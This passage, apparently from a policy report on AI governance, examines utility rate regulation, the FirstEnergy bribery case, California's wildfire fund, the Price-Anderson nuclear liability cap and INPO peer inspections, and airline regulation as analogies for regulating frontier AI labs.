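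The Court largely ended that dispute in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). The commission had valued Hope's interstate property at about $33 million, based on what the company had spent. Hope wanted it to consider the cost of replacing the property, which the company estimated at $97 million. At the 6.5 percent return the commission allowed, the difference between the two valuations came to about $4 million a year in earnings.

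The Court sided with the commission and set the standard that courts still apply. A fair return should match what investors earn in other businesses with similar risks, and it should be high enough to keep the company's finances sound and let it raise capital. The Court judged rates by their overall result rather than the method used to set them, so a company can't win just by finding a mistake in one step of the calculation.

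### Farms without power

The duty to serve had forced a gas company to extend its mains to Douglaston, but it did little for farms. In 1930 only about one American farm in ten had electric service, compared with roughly 85 percent of other homes. A mile of rural line could cost $2,000 and might reach only three or four farms. Companies commonly asked farmers to pay for the line themselves or guarantee a minimum bill. Many farms also lay outside any territory a company had agreed to serve.

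This seems inconsistent with the Averch-Johnson effect, since rural lines would have added to the companies' capital. But companies earn the return a commission allows only if customers pay it. Farmers could not have covered the cost of these lines, so city customers would have had to pay more, and large factories could have responded by generating their own power.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935. The agency first turned to the power companies, but their committee replied that few farms that needed electricity for major farm work still lacked it. The agency then lent most of its money to farmer-owned cooperatives at low interest. The cooperatives used standard designs and fewer poles, which brought the cost of a line below $1,000 a mile. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, and more than three-quarters by 1950. Cheap federal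 credit explains part of that growth, but the lower building costs suggest that the companies had overstated how hard it was to bring electricity to farms.

### Nuclear plants and stranded costs

From the 1960s, utilities invested heavily in nuclear power. The Congressional Budget Office reported in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. The Averch-Johnson effect may have made utilities too willing to build them, but it can't explain the whole overrun. Designs also changed during construction, many projects were poorly managed, and safety regulators added requirements, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

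The formula would have made customers pay for all of this, plus a return, but many commissions refused to apply it that way. During the 1980s they disallowed roughly $19 billion of power plant spending, mostly on nuclear plants, because they judged the spending wasteful or the plant unnecessary. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the *Hope* standard and let Pennsylvania exclude from rates about $35 million that Duquesne had spent on cancelled reactors, even though the company had acted prudently, because its overall return was still adequate. But customers on Long Island paid for most of the Shoreham reactor, which cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

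In the 1990s, some states began to let customers choose their electricity supplier. Many older plants could not earn back their cost at competitive prices. If a company still had $5 billion invested in a plant worth only $2 billion on the open market, the other $3 billion was a stranded cost. Moody's, the credit rating agency, estimated in 1995 that the industry faced $135 billion of these costs.

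Utilities pointed out that commissions had approved the plants and claimed compensation under the regulatory contract that Sidak and Spulber described. Large customers answered that the companies' returns had already paid them for taking risks. The contract claim failed in court, but legislatures needed the utilities' support to open the market, so they let them recover much of the money through special charges on customers' bills. In Ohio, FirstEnergy's customers paid nearly $7 billion in such charges.

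### The FirstEnergy bribery case

FirstEnergy's nuclear plants still struggled to compete, and the company went back to the state for a law, House Bill 6, that would make electricity customers pay about $1 billion to keep two of the plants open. Between 2017 and March 2020, FirstEnergy paid more than $59 million to Generation Now, a political group that Larry Householder secretly controlled, according to the Justice Department. The money helped Householder become speaker of the Ohio House, pass the bill in 2019 and defeat an attempt to repeal it by referendum.

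FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before the governor appointed him to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO). In its 2021 agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, the company admitted that the recipient had used his office to advance its interests in return. A company might want to buy the chairman's goodwill because, under the price formula, raising the allowed return by half a percentage point is worth $50 million a year to the utility in the example above.

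FirstEnergy agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. Lawmakers repealed the law's nuclear subsidy in 2021, but its other provisions still cost customers about half a billion dollars, as Kowalski reports in *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and he is serving a 20-year sentence. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 27 April 2026.

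In November 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) found that FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities had used a charge meant for modernising the grid to support an affiliate that ran power plants. It ordered them to pay $250.7 million, including three times the roughly $60 million that FirstEnergy had spent on House Bill 6. The charge had raised about $460 million, and consumer advocates wanted all of it returned, according to States Newsroom. In January 2026, the commission approved a settlement that replaced the order. The utilities agreed to return $249 million to customers and spend another $20 million helping poor households, and the commission dropped its civil penalties, according to News 5 Cleveland's *PUCO approves settlement returning $249 million to FirstEnergy customers*.

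Ohio tried the company's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, on bribery and other charges, but the jury deadlocked in March 2026. Randazzo had died while facing charges, and jurors had to consider whether he was a public official when he received the money, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). A grand jury indicted both men again in June, on a combined 22 counts. Both deny wrongdoing. In July, Ohio's attorney general expected the retrial to begin that autumn, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026).

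FirstEnergy paid large penalties, but its utilities kept their exclusive territories. A state can hardly close the only company that delivers electricity to millions of people, so the threat to withdraw protection was never very credible. The case also depended on federal prosecutors, because the commission's chairman was one of the people the company had paid.

### Computing hardware as the capital base

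If a commission applied the same formula to a frontier lab with $100 billion invested in chips and data centres, the lab would earn $9 billion a year at a 9 percent return. Another $10 billion of hardware would raise its annual profit by $900 million, but spending another $1 billion on safety researchers and testing would not raise it.

Under rate regulation, a lab could recover the cost of safety work from its customers, which would be an improvement on a competitive market, where the lab pays for it out of its own profit. But the lab would only recover what it spent on safety, while it would earn a return on the chips it bought. A lab that discovered how to train the same model on half the hardware could therefore lose up to half its profit once the commission adjusted its prices. Labs that rent their computing power would have a reason to buy it instead, since rent is an operating cost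 and earns no return.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete far sooner than power stations. If the lab's hardware lasted five years, the lab would need to spend about $20 billion a year to keep its profit from shrinking. If a better chip made the existing ones worthless sooner, the lab would have a stranded cost and would presumably ask its customers to cover it. Under the *Hope* standard, the lab could also ask for a return far above 9 percent, because investors in AI take much larger risks than investors in power lines.

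A commission could change these incentives by requiring approval before a lab added hardware to its capital base, which would give officials some control over how much computing power the lab used. It could also let the lab earn a return on safety spending, as some states do for utilities' energy efficiency programmes. The lab would then have a reason to spend more on safety, but not necessarily to spend the money well, so the commission would need enough expertise to judge whether the spending was effective.

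## California's wildfire fund

California offers its electric companies financial protection that depends partly on safety, unlike FirstEnergy's exclusive territory. Under a 2019 law, Assembly Bill 1054, the companies share a fund that pays for damage from fires their power lines start, and a company with a current safety certificate gets better terms from it. The fund is among the closest existing examples of trading financial protection for safety duties.

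### Strict liability and the PG&E bankruptcy

California's constitution entitles owners to compensation when public works damage their property. State courts have extended this rule, called inverse condemnation, to private electric companies. If a company's equipment was a substantial cause of a fire, the company must pay for the damaged property even if it did nothing wrong.

The courts reasoned that a utility could spread the cost of fire damage over all its customers, much as a government does through taxes. But a utility needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to raise its prices. In 2017 the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers $379 million for fires in 2007, because it judged that the company had managed its lines imprudently. A court could therefore hold a utility liable without finding it at fault, and shareholders would bear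 the cost unless the utility proved to the commission that it had been careful.

In November 2018 a worn transmission line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, started a fire that killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E expected claims of more than $30 billion from this and earlier fires and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

Six months later, the California Legislature passed *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019). Like Insull, the legislature argued in the bill that cheaper borrowing would keep prices down.

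### Who pays into the fund

The Act offered the companies a choice of two funds. The first would have lent a utility money to pay claims quickly. The utility would have repaid all of it and then asked the commission to let it recover the cost from customers. The second required shareholders to contribute as well, but limited what they might have to repay after a fire. Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had 15 days to decide, and both chose the second. PG&E joined too, on condition that it left bankruptcy by June 2020 under a plan the commission approved.

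The fund can pay about $21 billion in claims, and shareholders and customers each provide roughly half. Shareholders put in $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year after that, and the companies may not add any of this to customers' bills. PG&E's share is 64.2 percent, Edison's 31.5 percent and San Diego's 4.3 percent. The split depends mainly on how much land and how many miles of line each company has in dangerous areas. Customers pay $902.4 million a year until 2036.

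A company normally insures the first $1 billion of claims in a year, and the fund covers claims above that. The Act only changes who ultimately pays victims. It doesn't limit what they can claim, unlike the cap on nuclear liability.

### What the certificate requires

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a state agency, now issues the certificates, which last 12 months. The 2019 Act set these main conditions:

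- The company has an approved wildfire mitigation plan and is carrying it out. The plan covers inspections, tree trimming, stronger equipment and the rules for cutting off power in dangerous weather.
- It has agreed to act on the findings of its latest safety culture assessment.
- Its board has a safety committee whose members have relevant experience, and the board reports to the commission on safety.
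- It ties executives' bonuses to measurable safety targets. The Act suggests withholding the whole bonus after a fatal fire that the company caused, but does not require it.

The company reports its progress every quarter and hires an evaluator from a state list to check whether it did the work in its plan. If the company's documents meet the conditions, the state must issue the certificate within 90 days, and the old certificate stays valid in the meantime.

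Under the Act, a company without a certificate can still draw on the fund, but it loses a favourable burden of proof and a limit on repayment. Slides from the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (2019) nonetheless described the certificate as the way to "access the fund".

### Who bears the loss

After paying the victims, the company must ask the commission to review its conduct. The fund bears the costs the commission finds reasonable, and the company repays the rest.

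A company has to prove that it acted reasonably unless it has a certificate, in which case the commission must presume that it did. If a party to the case raises "serious doubt", the company has to dispel it. The standard is also fairly lenient, because reasonable conduct covers a range of acceptable practices, not just the best one.

A certified company's repayments over any three years cannot exceed 20 percent of its shareholders' investment in its power lines and related equipment. The company loses this cap if its certificate lapses, or if the fund's administrator finds that it consciously or wilfully disregarded people's safety.

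Suppose shareholders have $20 billion invested in a company's network, so the cap is $4 billion. A fire leads to $10 billion of claims. Insurance pays the first $1 billion and the fund pays the other $9 billion.

| Outcome of the review | Company repays ($ billion) | Fund absorbs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable conduct, with or without a certificate | 0 | 9 |
| Unreasonable conduct, with a certificate | 4 | 5 |
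| Unreasonable conduct, without a certificate | 9 | 0 |
| Wilful disregard of safety, with a certificate | 9 | 0 |

Shareholders have a strong reason to keep the certificate, because it saves them $5 billion if the commission rules against them and makes such a ruling less likely. If the certificate lowers the chance of losing from 60 to 40 percent, the expected repayment falls from $5.4 billion to $1.6 billion.

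Once a company has one, however, it has less incentive to prevent the worst fires. A careless company in this example would repay $4 billion whether the claims came to $5 billion or $20 billion. Customers provided about half of the fund, so they would bear part of the cost of the company's carelessness.

### Spending, ignitions and bills

The Act barred the three companies from earning their usual return for shareholders on the first $5 billion they spent on equipment to reduce fire risk. They spent far more than that, and between 2019 and 2023 the commission let them collect about $27 billion from customers for wildfire prevention and insurance.

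Wildfires now add as much as $41 a month to household bills, according to a state study described in *California Wildfires Drive Up Monthly Utility Bills, Report Says* (Pan, 2026). The charge for the fund averages about $6.50 a month across roughly 11.5 million customer accounts, including businesses, so most of the increase must come from other wildfire costs.

Some evidence suggests that the companies' lines now start fewer fires. After a large fire in 2021, PG&E began using settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second when something touches a line. In 2022 it reported 68 percent fewer ignitions on the fire-prone lines with these settings than the average for 2018 to 2020. These are the company's own figures, and weather varies from year to year. PG&E had also just been through bankruptcy and criminal probation, so the improvement is hard to credit to the certificate. A lower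 count also doesn't rule out a disaster, because one ignition in a windstorm can do more damage than hundreds on calm days.

Critics say the certificate rewards good plans more than good results. California's state auditor found in 2022 that the safety office had approved plans from utilities that had not shown they were prioritizing their riskiest lines. None of the conditions in the 2019 Act sets a limit on fires or overdue repairs.

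Utilities can point to the fall in ignitions, and regulators can point to a certificate's limits. An approved plan is no defence if the company breaks a safety rule, and opponents can still challenge the presumption that it acted reasonably. The state also has good reason not to withdraw a certificate simply because a fire has occurred, since even a careful company can be unlucky, and protection that disappeared after a fire would be worthless to lenders. But that argument doesn't apply to overdue repairs or missed inspections. The state could count those every year and make the certificate depend on the results. Liability shields proposed for AI developers raise a similar problem, because a regulator can read a lab's safety plan long before it learns whether the plan works.

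### The Eaton fire

Edison held a valid certificate, renewed weeks earlier, when the Eaton fire started in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles, on 7 January 2025. The fire killed 19 people and destroyed about 9,400 structures. The leading theory is that an idle Edison transmission line became energised during the windstorm. In August 2026 county investigators concluded that "glowing material" had fallen from Edison's towers into dry vegetation, according to Law360's *Edison Equip. Sparked Eaton Fire, LA County Report Finds*.

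Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, told investors in July that no other viable explanation had appeared. The same month, the company urged a judge not to find it liable for the property damage. In October, a judge ruled that Edison must face trial over a central claim in the lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026).

Edison settled one claim in September 2025. Under the fund's rules, a court-approved settlement was enough to make the fire eligible for coverage, even without the investigators' findings. The California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the public body that oversees the fund, reports that the fire could use up all the remaining money. The fund had previously paid only for two PG&E fires, and those payments totaled $1.13 billion by June 2026.

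Nobody yet knows the total. Estimates of the insured losses run from $7 billion to $22.8 billion. Insurers that compensate homeowners can claim against Edison, and two of them reportedly settled for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. At that rate, insurers' claims would come to about $4 billion to $12.5 billion. Claims for uninsured losses, injuries and deaths would add to that.

Most of the shareholder money in the fund came from PG&E, but Edison may end up using most of the fund. Under the 2019 Act, the cap on repayments also ended if the fund closed, so one company's fire could have ended the protection for all three utilities.

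Edison opened a programme in October 2025 to pay survivors directly, without a lawsuit. By July 2026 Edison had offered more than $750 million through it, according to *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (Claims Journal, 2026). But *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon, 2026) reports that only a fraction of survivors had used the programme by October. In mid-November survivors were still weighing offers as the payment and lawsuit deadlines approached.

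### Senate Bill 254 and the reforms that stalled

The legislature had already responded to the danger that Eaton would empty the fund. Senate Bill 254, signed in September 2025, reserved the original money for earlier fires and created a second account of up to $18 billion for later ones. Customers would provide $9 billion by paying the existing charge for another ten years, through 2045. Shareholders would provide $5.1 billion in annual payments from 2029, and another $3.9 billion if the account seemed likely to run out. The law also barred the companies from earning a profit on a further $6 billion of fire safety investment, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 254* (2025).

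The new account still held no money in mid-2026, and it will lapse if the administrator doesn't activate it by the end of 2028. A study required by the same law estimated that a fund would need $36 billion, twice what the legislature had authorised, to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years. The study's options included state-backed insurance and changes to utilities' liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom wanted to reduce what utilities pay after fires they cause, but had given up most of that plan by the end of August 2026. The remaining bill died the next day without a vote in the Assembly. LAist's *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session* (2026) reported that Newsom and the utilities opposed the bill, but Austin's *California lawmakers stall Newsom's wildfire liability bill* (2026) called it Newsom's own and said lawmakers thought it did too little for victims.

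PG&E then announced that it would postpone about $2 billion of investment (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026, *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). Its chief executive, Patti Poppe, warned in October that the legislature's inaction would become increasingly expensive for customers. PG&E may well need to save money, but the announcement also put pressure on lawmakers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to curb rising utility costs, which will be difficult if the state also needs a larger fund.

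The commission is only now completing its first review of fires that the fund has paid for. On 13 November it published a proposed decision that would let PG&E recover costs from fires in 2019 and 2021, according to the CPUC's *New Filings* (2026). PG&E will not have to repay the fund for any costs the commissioners accept as reasonable. The first of those fires was seven years ago, so even if the commissioners rejected some of the costs, the penalty would come too late to affect many of the managers responsible.

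## Nuclear power and the liability cap

California's wildfire law limits what a careless utility has to repay, but victims can still claim in full. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 goes further by capping the total that reactor owners owe for a nuclear accident, so victims depend on Congress for any damage above the cap. In return, owners must carry as much liability insurance as they can buy, pay towards accidents at one another's plants and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defences.

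### Why the industry wanted a limit

American companies could not own reactors until 1954. Congress then wanted them to build nuclear power stations, but nobody knew how likely a serious accident was. In March 1957 a government study by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers could cover only $60 million per reactor, even after pooling their capital.

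A utility could avoid this risk by building a coal plant. Reactor makers were arguably more exposed, because a supplier earned only the price of its equipment but might face claims over any reactor it had sold. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calls the limits on liability crucial to establishing the industry. The evidence for this is largely what companies told Congress, and they had a reason to exaggerate. But the gap between $60 million of insurance and $7 billion of damage makes their reluctance easy to believe.

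Congress first passed the Act for a ten-year term, hoping that insurers would know enough by then to cover the risk themselves. The nuclear industry still regards the cap as a prerequisite for building new reactors.

### Who pays after an accident

The original cap was $560 million, and the government promised to pay most of it. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from reactor owners. If an accident exhausted the private insurance, every owner would pay up to $5 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Congress raised that sum to $63 million in 1988, two years after Chernobyl, and it now rises with inflation.

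| Source of money | 1957 | 1987 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million |
| Federal government | $500 million | none | none |
| Payments from all reactor owners | none | $500 million | $15.8 billion |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | $660 million | $16.3 billion |

The 2025 figure is based on 95 reactors paying $165.9 million each, including a 5 percent surcharge. Unlike California's wildfire fund, this money stays with the companies until an accident happens. They would then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full sum would take more than six years.

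No accident has yet required payments from the second layer. The most expensive U.S. accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. By comparison, the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the cap applies separately to each reactor's release.

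In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The deadline matters only for new reactors, since existing ones keep their coverage for as long as they operate. Earlier extensions were much shorter, and each gave Congress a chance to require more of the owners, as it did in 1988. Congress can still change the terms, but it no longer faces a near deadline for revisiting them.

### Licensing and the power to shut a plant

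Reactor owners needed a federal licence before Price-Anderson existed and would still need one without it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over this work in 1975, reviews a plant's design and operation and normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each site. It can also order a plant to close. The cap doesn't depend on good behaviour in the way California's does, so an owner that ignores safety keeps its limit on liability but may lose the right to run its reactor.

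A 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $840,000 for every day it stands idle. That estimate uses figures from Taylor and Wolak (2012), who in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* put the running cost of a nuclear plant at about $15 per megawatt-hour, when wholesale electricity sold for $50 or more. Two idle days cost more than a year of liability insurance for the average site, which was about $1.5 million in 2025.

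The threat of a shutdown is also credible, because other power stations can usually replace a reactor's output. Ohio had no substitute for FirstEnergy's power lines. The NRC kept Nebraska's Fort Calhoun reactor shut until its owner corrected known safety problems. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2013* (2014) found the agency's enforcement inconsistent elsewhere.

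Some evidence suggests that closer review improves safety. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) found that reactors whose licensing reviews took longer went on to have fewer reportable safety events. However, reviews grew longer during the 1970s, when designs and operating practices were also changing, so the reviews may not explain all of the difference.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

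Before Three Mile Island, many utility executives treated a reactor as another kind of boiler and left its daily operation to others in the company. The accident showed them that a badly run plant elsewhere could ruin their own business. Another serious accident might have led the public and Congress to close every reactor in the country, including the safe ones. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", an idea that gave the political scientist Joseph Rees the title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other*.

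In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied it as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods as of 2010. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant during a review that lasted five or six weeks. INPO matched industry salaries, which the government could not, and had a budget of about $99 million.

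INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, while a 5 meant the plant should shut down. One executive called the method "management by embarrassment". In INPO's early years the companies had separate territories and could not take each other's customers, so the executives competed mostly for standing among their peers.

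The detailed reports are secret. INPO at first sent them to the whole industry, but Rees noticed that their authors were softening their criticism because chief executives worried about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, which let its staff be more candid but also meant that outsiders couldn't check the work. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector that the industry pays can be impartial.

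INPO's grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their own plants, separately from the policies that compensate the public. It charges less for sites with good grades and expects its members to belong to INPO. The NRC requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of this property insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, so a company could hardly leave INPO and operate as before.

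The case that made INPO's reputation also shows the limits of peer pressure. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. Further inspections, letters and a private meeting with the chief executive did not fix the problems. It took an order from the NRC, a government agency, to shut the plant in 1987, more than two years after the first report. An INPO panel later condemned the company's plan to reopen it, which helped remove several top executives responsible for the problems.

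*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) nonetheless calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and the record after 1979 is good. American reactors ran at less than half their maximum output in the early 1970s and at about 91 percent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same years, specialist companies took over many plants, and states began to reward high output.

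### Reactors sold out of rate regulation

From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at reactors that stayed under rate regulation. The research on Bell's patents used the same kind of comparison.

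Hausman counted fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, and measured workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, but the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other research found that the same sales raised output by about 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Running the reactors for longer could by itself have caused more accidents.

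Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their plants better because they bore the whole cost of a shutdown, whereas a regulated utility could often pass costs on to customers. But many buyers also ran several reactors and had more experience than the sellers, so the study can't fully separate the effect of better management from that of competition.

The improvement itself is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the criticisms. The evidence gives little support to the original fear and only weak support to the claim that competition made reactors safer.

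Catastrophes are too rare for any of these measures to capture their risk. High market prices could even increase that risk. Taylor and Wolak point out that wholesale electricity in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price a large reactor earns almost $3 million an hour, so its owner has a strong reason to postpone a shutdown it would otherwise accept. The study also can't show the effect of the liability cap, because every reactor in both groups had one.

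### Does the cap weaken care?

Critics of Price-Anderson call it a subsidy, because plant owners don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause. Defenders reply that it gives victims a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of such an accident, which nobody knows. In the 1980s, studies of individual plants estimated the yearly chance of a core meltdown at between 0.0002 and 0.1 percent.

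Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that costs the public $100 billion. Insurance and the owners' payments would cover $16.3 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $83.7 billion, so their expected loss would be about $8.4 million a year for each reactor.

But removing the cap would not make a utility pay $100 billion, because a company can't pay more than it owns. For this reason, Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a cap need not make companies less careful. If the cap is well above what a company is worth, and the company has to insure up to it, the company pays for more of the risk than it would if its liability were unlimited but it could go bankrupt. It also pays every year, through its premiums, rather than only after a disaster.

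Price-Anderson only partly works this way. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same $165.9 million into the second layer as the owner of every other reactor. In the example above, the danger from a company's own reactor adds less than $17,000 a year to its expected payments and about $1.6 million a year to the combined expected payments of the other 94 reactors' owners. Shared payments therefore give a company little reason to be careful, but they give its peers a good reason to watch it. This incentive can't be why the utilities founded INPO, because in 1979 the payment was only $5 million per reactor and they had much more to fear from a national shutdown.

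Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modelled a better design. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required new control-room displays and emergency procedures but set no fixed deadline for installing them. The model calculated when a utility would find it most profitable to comply:

| Payment after an accident | Years until installation |
|---|---|
| $5 million, the same for everyone | 3.81 |
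| $65 million, the same for everyone | 3.58 |
| $65 million, with 30 percent off for installing the system | 1.65 |

Raising the payment thirteenfold made little difference, while linking it to safety cut the delay by more than half. These results depend on assumptions about costs and accident rates, including that the new systems would prevent a tenth of accidents. A Senate bill at the time would have let the NRC charge some reactors less based on their hazards, but it didn't become law, and the payments are still equal. Private insurers do adjust their premiums for safety. In 1987, when the average premium was about $800,000, a good safety record could lower a reactor's premium by up to 20 percent, and a bad one could raise it by up to 30 percent.

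Owners have a larger incentive to prevent accidents because of what they could lose on the reactor itself. The cleanup at Three Mile Island was expected to cost $1 billion, about fourteen times what insurers paid to the public. Regulators also removed the plant from the capital on which the utility could earn a return. The risk of such losses, together with the NRC's power to close a plant, probably does far more for safety than the shared payments do. Hausman still considers owners' private incentives inadequate because of the cap, and thinks the good results after the sales depended on strict regulation.

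### What frontier AI has in common with nuclear power

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars use nuclear liability rules as a precedent. Some later proposals would similarly offer relief from liability to AI developers who obtain a safety certificate.

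There are few enough frontier labs for an arrangement like INPO's, whose president could fit 26 chief executives in one room. A disaster involving one lab's model could also bring restrictions on all of them, so each lab depends to some degree on the others' safety. But labs compete for the same customers, and one might gain business from a rival's accident if the government didn't intervene. The threat of a general shutdown also depends on having a substitute for the industry. Taylor and Wolak think banks lacked the nuclear industry's discipline partly because people regarded finance as essential. The more an economy relies on AI, the less believable a threat to shut it all down becomes.

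An AI accident may also leave the developer's own property unharmed, because a model that helps someone carry out an attack still works afterward. Labs would therefore lack one of the strongest incentives that reactor owners have to prevent accidents, the threat of losing the reactor in a meltdown, unless a regulator could make them withdraw the model.

Sharing information would also be harder for AI labs. American reactors used a small number of known designs at fixed sites. The oil spill commission warned that companies with more varied technology might worry that cooperating would expose trade secrets to competitors or break antitrust law, and both worries apply to AI labs.

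The labs also have nothing like the nuclear industry's operating record. Engineers can trace ways a reactor could fail through its pumps, valves and cooling systems, and operators have counted emergency shutdowns and other warning signs for decades. Trout expects insurers to manage without data on past losses by modelling the causes of an accident, as nuclear insurers do. That requires knowing the causes, and *Catastrophic Liability* concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that insurers and labs might not even agree on what counts as an "AI incident".

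In 1957 the nuclear industry had little of this knowledge either, and Congress granted the cap anyway. Reactor owners had that protection without peer inspections until INPO was created 22 years later, and only after a meltdown. A government that capped AI developers' liability today would be acting at a similarly early stage.

It would also have to decide what an inspector should look for. INPO's staff could tell that Peach Bottom was badly run when they found employees asleep, and the NRC could compare the plant with the terms of its licence. The labs have not settled on a common standard for when a model is too dangerous to run.

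## Airlines and banks: does protection from competition make firms safer?

American nuclear reactors did not clearly become less safe after utilities sold them to companies that faced competition, but serious accidents are too rare to settle the question. Airlines and banks provide more evidence because American law shielded both from competition for decades before weakening or ending that protection.

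There are two main reasons to expect a protected company to be safer. It may have more money to spend on safety, and it has more to lose if a disaster leads to the loss of a valuable licence. Airlines are the better test of the first idea, and banks are the better test of the second.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 put airline routes and fares under federal control, which soon passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, describe the law as protective regulation that the industry had wanted. The 16 existing national airlines kept their routes, and the CAB admitted no new national airline for 40 years. An airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor. In 1958, one airline had at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 busiest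 routes, and two airlines together had at least 90 percent on another 57.

The airlines had duties in return. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they needed the board's permission to stop serving a place. The board also approved their fares and rewarded airlines that kept up unprofitable routes by giving them profitable new ones, much as telephone and electricity companies used revenue from city customers to support rural service.

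Regulated fares were high. In the mid-1960s the cheapest flight from Boston to Washington cost $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which the board did not regulate because it flew only within California, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route 59 miles shorter. The economist Theodore Keeler estimated that regulated fares in 1968 were 20 to almost 100 percent above what competitive service would have cost.

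Yet the airlines earned only ordinary profits. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, buying newer aircraft and offering better service. The board had no legal power to limit their schedules. By the early 1970s, more than half their seats were empty, while airlines on California's unregulated routes had filled over 71 percent of theirs in the early 1960s. When the board raised fares to improve profits, the airlines added more flights and their costs rose again.

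Protection therefore raised prices without leaving the airlines much extra profit to spend on safety. It may still have improved safety, because the board refused to let airlines with older aircraft charge less. This encouraged them to buy jets, which were generally safer than propeller planes.

Safety regulation began earlier and had a different purpose. Aviation leaders had asked for it because they thought the public would not fly without it, and from 1926 the federal government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. The two kinds of regulation overlapped for a time. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the CAB wrote the safety rules from 1940, while another agency enforced them and certified pilots and aircraft. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. In 1958 Congress created the FAA, which took over the CAB's safety rules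 at the end of that year.

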